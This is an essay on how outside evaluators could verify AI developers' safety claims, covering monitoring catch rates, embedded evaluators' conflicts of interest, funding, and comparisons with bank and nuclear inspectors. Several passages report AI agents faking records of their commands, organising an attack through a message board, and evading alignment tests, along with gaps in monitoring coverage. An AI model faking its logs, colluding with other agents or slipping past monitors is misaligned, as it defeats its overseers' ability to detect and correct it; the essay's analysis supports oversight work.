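The idea grew out of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) sketches how a developer could build one for scheming. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also makes verifying developers' claims a central part of an audit, alongside checks against outside standards. OpenAI likewise describes outside evaluations as additional evidence for claims about what its models can do and how well its safeguards work. A claim made before the evaluation commits the developer to a position, so if the evaluator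 finds a flaw in its monitoring, the developer can't easily reply that it never relied on monitoring.

Apollo's claim about internal use is that the model has never tried to subvert oversight while working inside the company. The steps below are an illustration, but evaluators or developers have found most of the problems they include in practice.

The evaluator first has to make the statement precise enough to be proved wrong. A better version might be that, between July and September, none of the developer's internal agents tried to disable, evade or deceive the monitoring system. If the developer's main evidence is that the system raised no such alarm, the claim depends on whether the system covered the agents' work and could recognise an attempt, and whether staff read what it flagged.

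The evaluator needs to know which activity the monitoring software skips, because a tiny share of traffic can contain most of the danger. OpenAI has reported that its monitoring misses less than 0.1% of internal traffic, but according to GovAI, the software that reads models' reasoning did not run on the hacking tests from which the agents attacked Hugging Face. The evaluator should also send test traffic through the live system to check the developer's account of what is skipped.

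To measure how well the software recognises misbehaviour, the evaluator plants some and counts how much the software catches. In one set of METR's tests, the average catch rate rose from 52% to 80% when the software could read the agent's reasoning. Because even an 80% catch rate misses one attempt in five, the evaluator also reads a random sample of transcripts that raised no flag. If a sample of 1,000 contains no attempts, the evaluator can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of all unflagged transcripts contain one. If a developer has a million such transcripts, nearly 3,000 could still contain attempts.

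The transcripts may also be wrong. During the Hugging Face incident, agents learned to fake the record of the commands they had run. METR and Redwood Research found such techniques in roughly 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, and estimated that another 10% or so of the agents' activity was missing. An evaluator would have to compare a sample of transcripts with records that the agents could not alter, such as network logs.

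Finally, the evaluator tracks a set of flags to see who reviewed each one and when, because software or staff may filter out a correct warning before anyone with authority reads it.

A single clear attempt would refute the claim. If the evaluator finds none, it still can't confirm the claim, because no sample can show that something never happened. An honest evaluator might report that it found no attempts in the activity the software covered, give the catch rate for planted misbehaviour, and decline to endorse the claim for the hacking tests because nobody was monitoring them. It would also state whether redactions affected these findings. The developer could then fix the gap in monitoring or narrow its claim.

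This method is therefore much better at refuting claims than at confirming them. It should lead developers to replace "this has never happened" with something like "we would catch most attempts of this kind", which is less reassuring but which an evaluator can measure.

### Problems that nobody thought to claim

A developer can only make claims about dangers it has thought of. Before July, a company might have made many accurate claims about how its agents behaved individually. Probably no one would have thought to claim that hundreds of supposedly isolated agents would not organise an attack through a message board. An evaluator who checked only the company's claims could have approved them all and missed this danger.

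Apollo Research has a partial answer. It requires four claims, so a developer can't offer only those it expects to pass. The claims are also broad enough to cover some unexpected problems. But they are all about scheming, and a careless agent or a manager who ignores an alarm can do harm without scheming.

METR's work has been broader. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR assessed whole companies rather than single models, and asked whether their internal agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run by themselves without human knowledge or permission. It drew on its own tests, information from the developers, published documents and the attack on Anthropic's monitoring system, and it plans to repeat the assessment periodically. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR also said it aimed to begin tracking models' unintended behaviours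 systematically in 2026. Such tracking lets an evaluator record a strange behaviour even if it contradicts none of the developer's claims, and see whether it becomes more common.

A broad survey can also miss misaligned behaviour, so finding none is reassuring only if the tests would have detected it. A Redwood Research blog post applies this point to the part of METR's framework about motive. The tests are reliable only if the model cannot evade them and training has not hidden the bad behaviour without removing it. GovAI reports, for example, that Anthropic's automated alignment tests did not detect severe misalignment in "Hacker-Opus", a model that sought rewards and was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack.

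It is also harder to hold a company to account with a survey. Suppose an evaluator finds that agents take unauthorised shortcuts in 2% of long tasks. Without a claim or a threshold, the developer can acknowledge the result and change nothing. If it had claimed that the rate was below 0.5%, it would have to explain why the evaluator found a higher one.

The two methods complement each other reasonably well. A survey can reveal behaviours the developer had not considered, and the developer can then make claims about them for the evaluator to test in the next quarter. The industry's own guidance allows for both. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) distinguishes between checking whether a developer's assessment supports its conclusions and applying independent methods to the same question. But a contract that pays only for checking the developer's assessment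 would leave the evaluator no time to apply independent methods. GovAI's rule on access would help, since the developer would have to grant requests for further information or give the evaluator a specific reason for refusing.

### Strict rules in a small field

The conditions are demanding in combination because they call for every developer to host several expert organisations that work there continuously and do no other significant business with the developer. METR has six people at Anthropic. If five developers each hosted three teams of that size, they would need 90 evaluators, and some of the work requires the expertise of a senior alignment researcher. GovAI accepts that few organisations are qualified, and that embedding may take staff away from research and pre-release testing.

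Many people who know how developers train their models learned it by working for one. They may still hold shares in that developer or have close friends there. GovAI thinks that excluding everyone with a past connection would be impractical and undesirable. It prefers that evaluators disclose their connections and wait before joining a developer they have assessed. Some senior American bank examiners face a one-year restriction of this kind. Apollo Research bars anyone with a financial interest in a developer from working on evaluations of it. Apollo's rule seems about right, since a person with shares in one company can still help evaluate another.

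There is a good case for being stricter with organisations than with individuals. Colleagues can check the work of someone who used to work for the developer, but if the whole organisation depends on the developer's business, they all have the same reason to be lenient. METR's *Featured Research* states that METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, although developers give it access and free use of their models. The Forum's rule would allow this as long as the help did not depend on the findings.

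Developers may also refuse terms they find too strict. GovAI considers an exit clause, under which a developer could block the findings and let the public learn only the purpose and dates of the assessment. This might persuade nervous companies to take part, and the harm would be limited because readers would usually take a withdrawal as bad news, whereas quiet edits to a report would give them no warning. But a company could blame a withdrawal on cost or security, and the public would still not know what was wrong. GovAI ultimately recommends that developers have no power to block findings, and its discussion of the exit clause supports that recommendation.

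Evaluators have some bargaining power because they are scarce. If METR, Apollo and a few others all refused weak terms, a developer would struggle to find replacements with the same credibility. But each also has a reason to accept such terms, because an evaluator that declines learns nothing and may lose its place to someone less demanding. Transluce agreed to its six-week engagement at OpenAI within two months of its chief executive signing the Forum's letter. The signatories wanted their conditions "increasingly standardized, codified, and enforced". The Forum has written a standard, AEF-1, that some evaluators have begun to use, but cannot make developers accept it.

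## The case for monitors who answer to public authority

A legislature could make developers accept the Forum's conditions, and some people think only legislation would be enough. They object that under a contract, the company being reviewed helps write the terms. They want rules that no developer can revoke: a right of entry for monitors, a duty for monitors to report to an official body, and penalties for obstruction.

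Each of these powers would have been useful this year. A right of entry would end OpenAI's say over who joins its assessors' teams and whom they may interview. A duty to report would ensure that a regulator learned of a failure even if the company preferred to wait ten weeks. A penalty for withholding records would have given OpenAI a reason to check for gaps in its transcripts before METR and Redwood Research pointed them out.

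Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California assemblywoman behind the two laws on evaluators that the governor signed in September, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators can have a conflict of interest because they contract with the companies they assess. Critics quoted in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) compare the current arrangement to asking the biggest banks to prevent a financial crisis. *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026) suggests that voluntary access may last because it could keep legislators away.

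This suspicion is only partly fair to Amodei, who has asked governments to require embedded evaluators at other companies. In June he also called for a government agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models, much as an aviation regulator can ground aircraft, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*. But under his plan the embedded evaluators would still come from private organisations such as METR.

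Wills (2025), in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, argues for oversight by public officials. Under what lawyers call supervision, an agency's staff can demand information and have wide discretion over what to ask for and how to respond. Wills thinks governments should use supervision only if no other form of regulation would work, supervision could achieve its goal, and that goal matters more than the risk of giving officials so much discretion. He argues that supervising the leading AI developers meets these conditions.

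*Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on LessWrong that builds on Wills's work, argues that supervisors need discretion over what they ask for. A company that knows exactly what it must report can make those numbers look good and neglect the rest, which is harder if the supervisor can ask for anything. The supervisor would first check how the developer manages risk, then investigate further if something looked wrong, perhaps by trying to replicate a surprising test result. Wills would also let supervisors delay, modify or reverse the release of a model. Such supervision is expensive, so it makes sense only where accidents are very damaging and companies are few. The essay counts three to six American companies at the frontier and notes that banks usually pay for their own supervision through fees.

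### Who does this work elsewhere

Anthropic compared METR's role to that of the examiners stationed in the largest banks, as Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted by Global Security Mag, thinks the analogy works against the company. He says large banks have whole teams of examiners, rotating staff, and processes that have been examined for decades, while six people at an AI developer will spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. According to the LessWrong essay, the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 staff to each of the eight largest banking groups in 2014, and other agencies sent their own examiners.

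The table compares METR with three kinds of monitor that answer to the state. They differ from METR more in authority than in numbers. Corporate monitors are outsiders, often former prosecutors, whom a company accepts as part of a settlement after misconduct.

| Monitor | People | What they may demand | Whom they tell | If the company obstructs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank examiners | 15 to 20 from the Federal Reserve at each of the largest groups (2014) | Anything about the bank's affairs; at national banks, answers under oath | Their agency | Fines, or up to five years in prison |
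| Nuclear resident inspectors | At least two at each plant | The access of a regular employee, without notice | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Fines, or an order to shut down |
| Corporate monitors | One appointee, with a hired team that varies in size | Whatever the settlement allows, usually records and interviews | Prosecutors and the company | Prosecutors can extend the settlement or revive the charges |
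| METR at Anthropic | Six | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment staff can see | Anthropic and the public | METR can say so publicly |

The nuclear rule, which GovAI cites as a precedent, comes closest to what AI developers have promised. For decades it has required American nuclear plants to give resident inspectors "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". It also forbids staff to warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived, unless the inspector asks them to.

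Official status does not guarantee such powers. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, but during routine work its inspectors can visit only agreed points within declared sites. GovAI notes that governments must consent to each inspector. A law that let AI developers limit access and refuse inspectors in similar ways would be little better than OpenAI's contracts.

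### What the inspectors missed

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, had about 65 examiners stationed at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when traders in the bank's London office lost at least $6.2 billion. A Senate subcommittee found that the bank had left the trades out of its routine reports. It also found that the examiners had not followed up when the traders' unit repeatedly broke its risk limits or when some of its regular reports stopped coming.

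METR faced the same problem at OpenAI, since outsiders mostly see what insiders collect for them. The LessWrong essay admits that supervisors cannot read everything and that bank employees can always talk privately in person, but it argues that evasion would be even easier under other forms of regulation. That is probably true, but a legislature still couldn't tell from it how much a team of 20 would miss.

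Silicon Valley Bank shows a different weakness. When it failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory warnings, about three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had not fully grasped how vulnerable the bank had become, and had been too slow to make it fix the problems they did find. They had all the legal powers they needed to force those fixes. A monitor with a right of entry can fail in the same way if the agency behind it is slow to act.

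The best-known failure of nuclear inspection came to light in 2002 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Leaking boric acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the coolant. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the nuclear regulator should have caught the corrosion. Inspectors had excellent access and had seen signs of a leak, but they did not treat those signs as urgent, partly because the agency thought of the plant as a good performer.

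Corporate monitors have a mixed record too. In 2012 HSBC admitted that weak controls had let drug cartels launder money through the bank. It paid $1.9 billion and accepted a monitor for five years. The FinCEN Files, leaked records published in 2020 by BuzzFeed News and the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, showed that HSBC had moved money for the operators of a Ponzi scheme during those years. The monitor's job was to assess the bank's controls, not to approve individual payments, so this doesn't prove that he did it badly. But it does show that the kind of misconduct that led to a monitor's appointment can continue while the monitor is at work.

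Inspection should not be judged only by its failures, because the accidents that inspectors prevent rarely make the news. *The Case For Strong, Effective Banking Supervision* (Barr, 2025) cites research that banks under closer supervision are safer than their peers and just as profitable. Barr is a governor of the Federal Reserve and used to run its supervision, so he is defending his own institution. But he also led a review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure that sharply criticized his own staff. The research suggests that supervision is worth having even though examiners miss a lot.

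### Inspecting without settled rules

Bank examiners can compare a bank's capital with a legal minimum. Nuclear inspectors have detailed operating limits for each reactor, and engineers can estimate how often a given design would suffer core damage. AI has no equivalent, and NPR reports that evaluators work without a uniform set of rules.

AI systems also change much faster than reactors. The Leap Blog (2026) discusses how financial regulators should treat banks that rent AI models. These models change continuously and behave probabilistically, and even the bank cannot fully inspect them. If regulators respond by demanding more documentation, banks may pick the models that are easiest to document. Developers know their own models much better than a bank knows a rented one, but they could similarly favour the safety methods that are easiest to document for an inspector.

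The LessWrong essay argues that flexible supervision is more attractive because, without agreed measures, nobody can write good fixed rules yet. JPMorgan's losses support this to some extent. Banks had an accepted measure of trading risk, called value at risk, which estimates how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. In January 2012 JPMorgan's London unit changed how it calculated this measure, which cut its reported risk by about half. An examiner who asked why the number had fallen, instead of being reassured by it, might have found the trouble.

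But discretion is also harder to use without rules. An examiner who tells a bank to raise more capital can cite its capital ratio, while an inspector who told a developer to stop its largest training run would have to rely on a judgement about disputed evidence. The developer would contest that judgement, and a cautious agency might back down, as bank supervisors have done even with much better evidence.

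Public inspectors could avoid much of this difficulty by first checking what developers do. They don't need a theory of deception to find out whether monitoring software covered a dangerous test, whether staff read its warnings, or whether the company reported an incident on time. OpenAI's failures in July were partly of this kind. A law could impose such duties now and leave the question of how safe a model must be until the science improves. Inspectors would then have clear rules to enforce, though they could still approve a dangerous model if the developer had followed good procedures.

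Basing inspectors at the developer matters less than the image of a resident inspector suggests. Nuclear inspectors live near their plants because they need to look at pipes and pumps, but British bank regulators mostly don't station staff in banks. According to the LessWrong essay, AI inspection will probably be more like bank regulation, although inspectors should examine a model's internal workings at the company for security.

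### Sharing the outlook of the firm

Inspectors who spend years with the same company can become too lenient. Some hope for a well-paid job there. Others come to see things as the company's staff do, which is harder to detect because nobody has to behave dishonestly. Economists and lawyers call both problems regulatory capture. The LessWrong essay accepts that capture is worse under supervision than under other kinds of regulation, because supervisors choose what to investigate and how severely to respond.

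Carmen Segarra, an examiner from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York stationed at Goldman Sachs, concluded that Goldman had no adequate policy on conflicts of interest. She said her superiors pressed her to change the finding and then dismissed her in 2012, after seven months. The New York Fed denied dismissing her over the finding, and a court threw out her lawsuit without deciding whether her account was true. But she had secretly recorded meetings, and the recordings, which journalists published in 2014, showed supervisors worrying a great deal about how to raise problems politely. A few years earlier, a report that the New York Fed itself commissioned had described a culture of deference to banks.

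Davis-Besse had a similar problem. In late 2001 the nuclear regulator let the plant run for several weeks past the date by which staff had wanted the reactor lid inspected. The agency's inspector general later found that it had done so largely to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown, which the agency disputed. The officials who made the decision worked at headquarters, so keeping inspectors away from the plant would not have helped.

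Capture would be a serious risk in AI, where evaluators and developers come from the same small community and often know each other. An official inspector would probably be a former employee of a developer, a future one, or both. The nuclear regulator limits resident inspectors to about seven years at a site. Rotation means that each new inspector has to learn how the company works, but this may be less of a drawback in AI, where detailed knowledge of a developer's systems goes out of date within months.

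Evaluators under contract are vulnerable to capture too, and they also have to worry that developers will stop inviting outsiders in. METR and Redwood Research had this worry after the Hugging Face attack. An official may hope for a job at the developer, but the developer cannot end the official's access. On balance, this makes officials the better monitors, provided that the law also restricts where they can work next.

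### Experts, politics and stolen secrets

The most immediate objection to official monitors is that governments lack people who could do the job. Hatheway (2026) writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go into the private sector and that most researchers able to evaluate the leading models work for the companies that build them.

A legal power can have little effect if the agency lacks the staff to use it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal to make developers submit models to the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation before release. The Center could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the Center missed a deadline, so the requirement's effect would depend on whether the Center could keep up with submissions.

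Placing teams of 20 at each of five developers would take 100 people, which is few for a government agency but a lot for this field. Fees from developers could pay for competitive salaries. Another solution is to follow the model of corporate monitors, in which private experts do the work but must report to a public body. METR's staff, for example, could do the same work at Anthropic as they do now, but with a legal right to be there and a duty to tell a regulator what they find. This seems the most practical way to get publicly accountable monitors inside developers soon, because the state wouldn't have to recruit a whole profession first. However, the usual process for appointing a corporate monitor would be too slow, because it begins only after a company has done something wrong.

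Political control is a harder problem. In February 2025, the acting head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the agency that protects bank customers, ordered its staff by email to stop all supervision and examination, something the banks could not have done. That November, Barr warned of growing pressure to reduce the number of bank examiners, dilute banks' ratings and narrow the legal meaning of "unsafe and unsound".

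The current American administration would probably not appoint demanding inspectors. President Trump recently praised AI executives for "tremendous self-policing", according to CNBC. In May the White House considered having the National Security Agency and other security officials oversee reviews of new models. Hatheway objected that a process run by intelligence officials and shaped by industry would be no better than trusting chief executives. A hostile administration could also use inspections to punish a developer for criticising it.

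Politicians would argue about the inspectors' beliefs as well. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports attacks on some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good and often worry about AI catastrophe. Fixed terms, funding from fees and a duty to publish some findings would make political interference harder, but Congress could repeal all of them. Having both official monitors and evaluators under contract would give some protection, because a government and a developer are unlikely to want to hide the same problem at the same time, though it would give little if the two were allies.

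The third worry is theft, because an agency that held the secrets of every leading developer would be a better target for spies than any single developer. In April 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told Congress that hackers had broken into its staff's emails, which contained highly sensitive information about the condition of banks. JPMorgan and BNY reportedly cut back what they sent to the agency electronically. Bank examination depends on secrecy, so a breach like this can reduce examiners' access to information as well as harm the banks.

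Inspectors can reduce this risk by leaving records where they are. GovAI notes that the European Central Bank's inspectors work in lockable rooms at the bank they are inspecting and get read-only access to its systems. AI inspectors could do the same and take away only their findings, although a list of unfixed weaknesses would itself be valuable to a thief. Supervisors may also need to see training algorithms, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets, because the danger may come from the training method itself. The LessWrong essay goes too far in suggesting that they will seldom need to.

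### Whether any monitor could be enough

Some people think that better monitors, public or private, would not solve the problem and that developers should stop. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction. His resignation led to what Ough describes as the loudest calls yet for the American government to step in.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the fullest case for a halt in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that because developers train models rather than design them piece by piece, nobody can specify or reliably check what goals a model will end up with. They also argue that a system much more capable than people would probably pursue goals that leave no room for human survival, and that people would not get a second try.

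If this is right, a monitor can at best report that a model is dangerous, but can't tell the developer how to make a safe one, because nobody knows how. The record of banks and reactors is then less reassuring than it looks. Regulators learned from Silicon Valley Bank because the economy survived its failure, and workers at Davis-Besse found the hole before the lining gave way. Inspectors who miss things and improve afterwards are good enough only where the first serious failure is survivable. A favourable report might even make matters worse by reassuring people who would otherwise have demanded a halt.

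Amodei wants to slow AI development without halting it. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine" of such lessons, and he believes an extra year or two of work before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. He also fears that authoritarian states would take the lead if careful developers stopped.

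Much of this dispute depends on whether failures in today's models resemble those of much more capable ones. If they do, monitors can help developers learn from failures while the damage is still small. But if a more capable model would hide its aims until it could no longer be stopped, years of good reports would be little evidence of how it would behave. The Hugging Face attack gives some support to both sides. It was a clear warning that did limited damage, as Amodei would hope, but OpenAI was slow to recognise its own agents.

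A halt would also need monitors. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international ban on large, unmonitored collections of advanced chips, with a limit as low as eight of the best chips of 2024. Inspectors would have to find data centres and check what the chips were being used for. This is technically easier than determining whether a model is deceptive. But the inspectors would need a right of entry in every country that could build a large data centre, including China, and no government has come close to agreeing to this.

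Strong supervision could also have much the same effect as a halt. Suppose a supervisor could block a training run until the developer showed that the run was safe. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the science, no developer could show this for a sufficiently capable model, so the supervisor would have to keep blocking the run. Development would usually continue if the supervisor instead had to prove that the run was dangerous.

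## Who chooses the monitor and who pays

Besides setting a monitor's powers, a legislature would have to decide who appoints the monitor and who pays. Anthropic and OpenAI have already made these choices for their voluntary contracts.

A developer that pays a monitor can threaten to stop paying. The power to choose the monitor is less obvious but may matter more, because a developer can use it without pressuring anyone. Suppose four evaluators are available to examine a model with a serious flaw, and their chances of finding it are 80%, 60%, 50% and 30%. If an outsider picked one at random, the chance of finding the flaw would be 55%. If the developer knew which evaluator was weakest and hired that one, the chance would fall to 30%, even if the evaluator worked honestly and published everything.

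A developer that wants people to believe an evaluator's report has a reason to choose a strict evaluator. Anthropic and OpenAI both chose METR, which had already found weaknesses in both companies' monitoring systems. Readers can judge METR by its public record, but most organisations in this young field don't have one.

| Arrangement | Who usually pays | Example | What the company still controls |
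|---|---|---|---|
| The developer picks and pays | The developer | Accenture at Anthropic | The choice, the fee and any renewal |
| The developer picks an evaluator that has its own money | Donors | METR at Anthropic | The choice and any renewal |
| A public body approves a list and the company picks from it | The company | Certifiers of medical devices in Europe | The choice within the list, the fee and any renewal |
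| A court or agency appoints or approves the monitor | The company | Corporate monitors in the United States | At most, the nominations |

### Anthropic and Accenture

Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. Faculty, Accenture's British AI business, leads the work. Accenture completed its purchase of Faculty in March, according to ABC Money's *Accenture-Anthropic Deal Puts $1bn Each Behind AI Safety* (2026). The team will assess the alignment of Anthropic's models, test their safeguards and try to make the models misbehave. Accenture says Faculty has tested models for some of the world's leading AI developers.

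Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the evaluation. Each company also expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes this as money for building capacity in the field, while Accenture's press release describes it as investment "in AI safety", which could cover much more. Neither investment is a binding commitment or a fee for the evaluation, so readers can infer little from the $1 billion figure about how much Accenture could lose if Anthropic dislikes its findings.

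Anthropic and Accenture were already business partners. In December 2025 they set up a group within Accenture devoted to Claude, Anthropic's family of models, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it. They also began selling a joint product to help large companies adopt Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and agreed to invest together in a centre for designing new products. Amodei said in the announcement that Accenture's use of Claude Code would be Anthropic's largest deployment yet (Anthropic, 2025).

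Stanciuc (2026) pointed out this overlap in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, the day after Anthropic named Accenture. The AI Evaluator Forum had published its rule that an evaluator should have no other significant business with the developer on the same day as Anthropic's announcement. Accenture seems to clearly break that rule.

Accenture's sales of Claude are probably a bigger problem than the evaluation fee. Accenture recommends Claude to banks, hospitals and government departments, and is developing products for them with Anthropic. If Faculty found that Claude often deceives its users, Accenture would have to publish a finding that could embarrass its consultants and alarm its clients. This would give it a reason to be lenient even if Anthropic applied no pressure.

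Accenture as a whole does not depend on Anthropic's goodwill, but Faculty's evaluators and the consultants who sell Claude may each depend on it heavily. Accenture's annual revenue is about $70 billion, so even $200 million a year from Anthropic would be less than 0.3% of it, and missing a disaster could cost Accenture far more. The auditor Arthur Andersen was in a similar position with the energy company Enron, which paid it $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. That was well under 1% of Andersen's revenue, but Enron mattered much more to the partners who handled its account than to the firm as a whole. Andersen approved accounts that hid enormous debts, and the scandal destroyed the firm. (Accenture used to be Andersen's consulting arm, but separated from it before the scandal.)

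Accenture also sells OpenAI's products, under a similar partnership announced a few days before the one with Anthropic (Constellation Research, *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale*, 2025). This slightly reduces the conflict, because a client who gave up Claude after a bad report might let Accenture install a rival model. But Accenture is free to become an embedded evaluator at other developers, and at OpenAI it would have the same conflict.

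Anthropic says that Accenture's evaluations will draw on its knowledge of how businesses use AI. This knowledge is useful because some failures appear only when a model is doing ordinary work for a client. But Accenture gained much of it by selling AI to those businesses, so an evaluator with the same experience and no conflict of interest would be hard to find.

Anthropic largely concedes the objection about payment. It said it would fund Accenture directly because the work was urgent, but that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources" (The Straits Times, *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*). Until such a system exists, it plans to use different arrangements for different evaluators (Asianet Newsable, *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*).

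This is a reasonable answer about who should pay, but Accenture would still be selling Claude even if a government paid Faculty's fees. Accenture could reduce the problem by keeping Faculty's evaluators apart from the Claude group, barring anyone who sells Claude from deciding the evaluators' pay or promotion, and separately publishing what it earns from Faculty's fees and from Claude sales.

Anthropic has relied on METR as well as Accenture, but it pays only Accenture. In October METR was the only evaluator in the top tier of Anthropic's access scheme, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. Accenture therefore apparently had less access than METR.

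### Evaluators with their own money

Most of METR's funding comes from donations. METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, and Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) reports that it also refuses money from employees of the developers it evaluates. In August METR announced that it had raised $71 million in six months. Its donors include the Sijbrandij Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts and organisations linked to effective altruism. Anthropic could end METR's access, but METR would still be able to pay its staff.

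Some support comes in kind. METR gets free use of developers' models, and OpenAI has said it compensates outside testers with either money or subsidised computing, according to the marketing company Stan Ventures. Free use differs from a fee because an evaluator needs it to test the model and can't spend it on salaries. A developer could still hamper an evaluator by cutting the allowance partway through an assessment. A contract could prevent this by fixing a minimum allowance before work starts.

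David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Some METR staff did come from Anthropic, and Beth Barnes, who founded and runs METR, used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind. But excluding people with such ties would rule out most of the field, which is why GovAI prefers disclosure and waiting periods.

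Kevin Bass alleges in a long Substack post that METR is tied to Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who owned part of Anthropic. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* summarises the post without having checked it. Forbes reported that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved a stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit in early 2025. Forbes later put the stake at no more than 0.8% of the company, which would be worth over $7 billion at Anthropic's valuation in May. Bass claims that this wealth helps to fund the Good Ventures Foundation and the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, and that they support METR.

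Moskovitz replied that the foundation holds all the shares and that he gets no personal benefit from them. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, said the shares did not literally go to it. A commenter answered that Coefficient Giving and Anthropic are still close, because Holden Karnofsky co-founded Coefficient Giving and is married to Amodei's sister Daniela.

Moskovitz's reply addresses the suspicion that he is enriching himself, but not the foundation's interest. A foundation that owns part of Anthropic has more to give away when Anthropic does well. If such a foundation provided much of METR's budget, METR's staff might worry about publishing something that lowered Anthropic's value. Bass has described a possible motive but has not shown that it affected any finding. METR has published flaws in Anthropic's monitoring and told readers when Anthropic removed important evidence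 from a report, which one would not expect from a captured evaluator.

Donors can also bias an evaluator in the opposite direction. Someone who gives money because they fear an AI catastrophe may be more impressed by alarming results than by reassuring ones. METR could address both concerns by publishing how much each large donor gives and whether that donor holds shares in a developer, and by limiting how much of its budget can come from any one donor.

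A bigger drawback is that donations won't pay for a whole profession. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need "a viable business model". Foundations can support METR and a few similar groups, but they might move on to other causes just as legislatures begin to rely on those groups.

### OpenAI's say over people and projects

OpenAI has drawn much less criticism for its choice of organisations than for its terms. thezvi calls Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire "four good picks". But Mother Jones reported that in many cases OpenAI also approves each person on these organisations' teams.

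A developer has good reason to vet people who will see its secrets, since they could leak them to rivals or spies. OpenAI has protocols on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods, which could reduce part of that risk. An unlimited veto would also let a developer exclude an evaluator for having asked awkward questions. There is no public evidence that OpenAI has done this, but evaluators who hope to be approved again may become more cautious even if they are never refused.

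A safer rule would let a developer refuse a person the evaluator proposes only for listed reasons, such as a failed background check or a financial conflict, and would require the developer to give the reason in writing. The evaluator could then publish how many people the developer had refused, so readers would know, for example, if the developer had turned down three teams before accepting the one that wrote the report.

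OpenAI also agreed a separate project with each organisation. Boise State Public Radio reports that Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety employees OpenAI recently fired, argued that embedded auditing will fail if auditors are "hired to do a specific job". A developer that hires auditors by the project helps choose what they examine as well as who they are. Mikita Balesni, another of the three, said he had watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and scope, although Altman had already promised employee-like access. He asked his colleagues why they were having these conversations at all.

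Narrow projects have some advantages. Apollo's team can spend four months studying scheming instead of learning a little about everything. But nobody outside OpenAI is responsible for noticing which questions the projects leave out. Having the board's safety committee choose the projects, instead of the managers whose work is under review, would be a modest improvement. So would leaving part of each evaluator's time free for questions of its own choosing.

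Goodfire has the most unusual relationship with OpenAI. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down because it thought it could be more valuable in other ways. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire's founders care about more than money. But Goodfire might get another offer, and accepting it would make its owners much richer. That gives them a stronger reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI than any evaluation fee could.

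The Forum's rule against ownership would apply only after a purchase. A better rule would also bar the developer and evaluator from negotiating a sale during the assessment and for a year or two afterwards. Such a rule matters less while Goodfire mainly helps OpenAI's own researchers, because the public is not relying heavily on its verdict, but it would matter a lot if OpenAI later cited Goodfire's work as evidence that a model was safe.

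### Approved lists and pooled money

A public body could limit the developer's choice by approving a list of evaluators. California's new registry might become the basis for such a list. The state could remove evaluators from it for careless work, and evaluators would have to disclose conflicts of interest to someone other than their client.

Europe has long used this method for medical devices. National authorities approve the organisations that certify devices, and the manufacturer picks one and pays it. One of these organisations, TÜV Rheinland, certified the French company PIP, which secretly filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV's inspectors visited for years without discovering the fraud, which French regulators exposed in 2010. PIP worked hard to deceive them, so the case doesn't prove that TÜV was lenient because PIP paid it, but it does show that approval did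 not guarantee that an evaluator would look hard enough. A list of approved evaluators can also entrench the first few organisations on it. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of entities control oversight.

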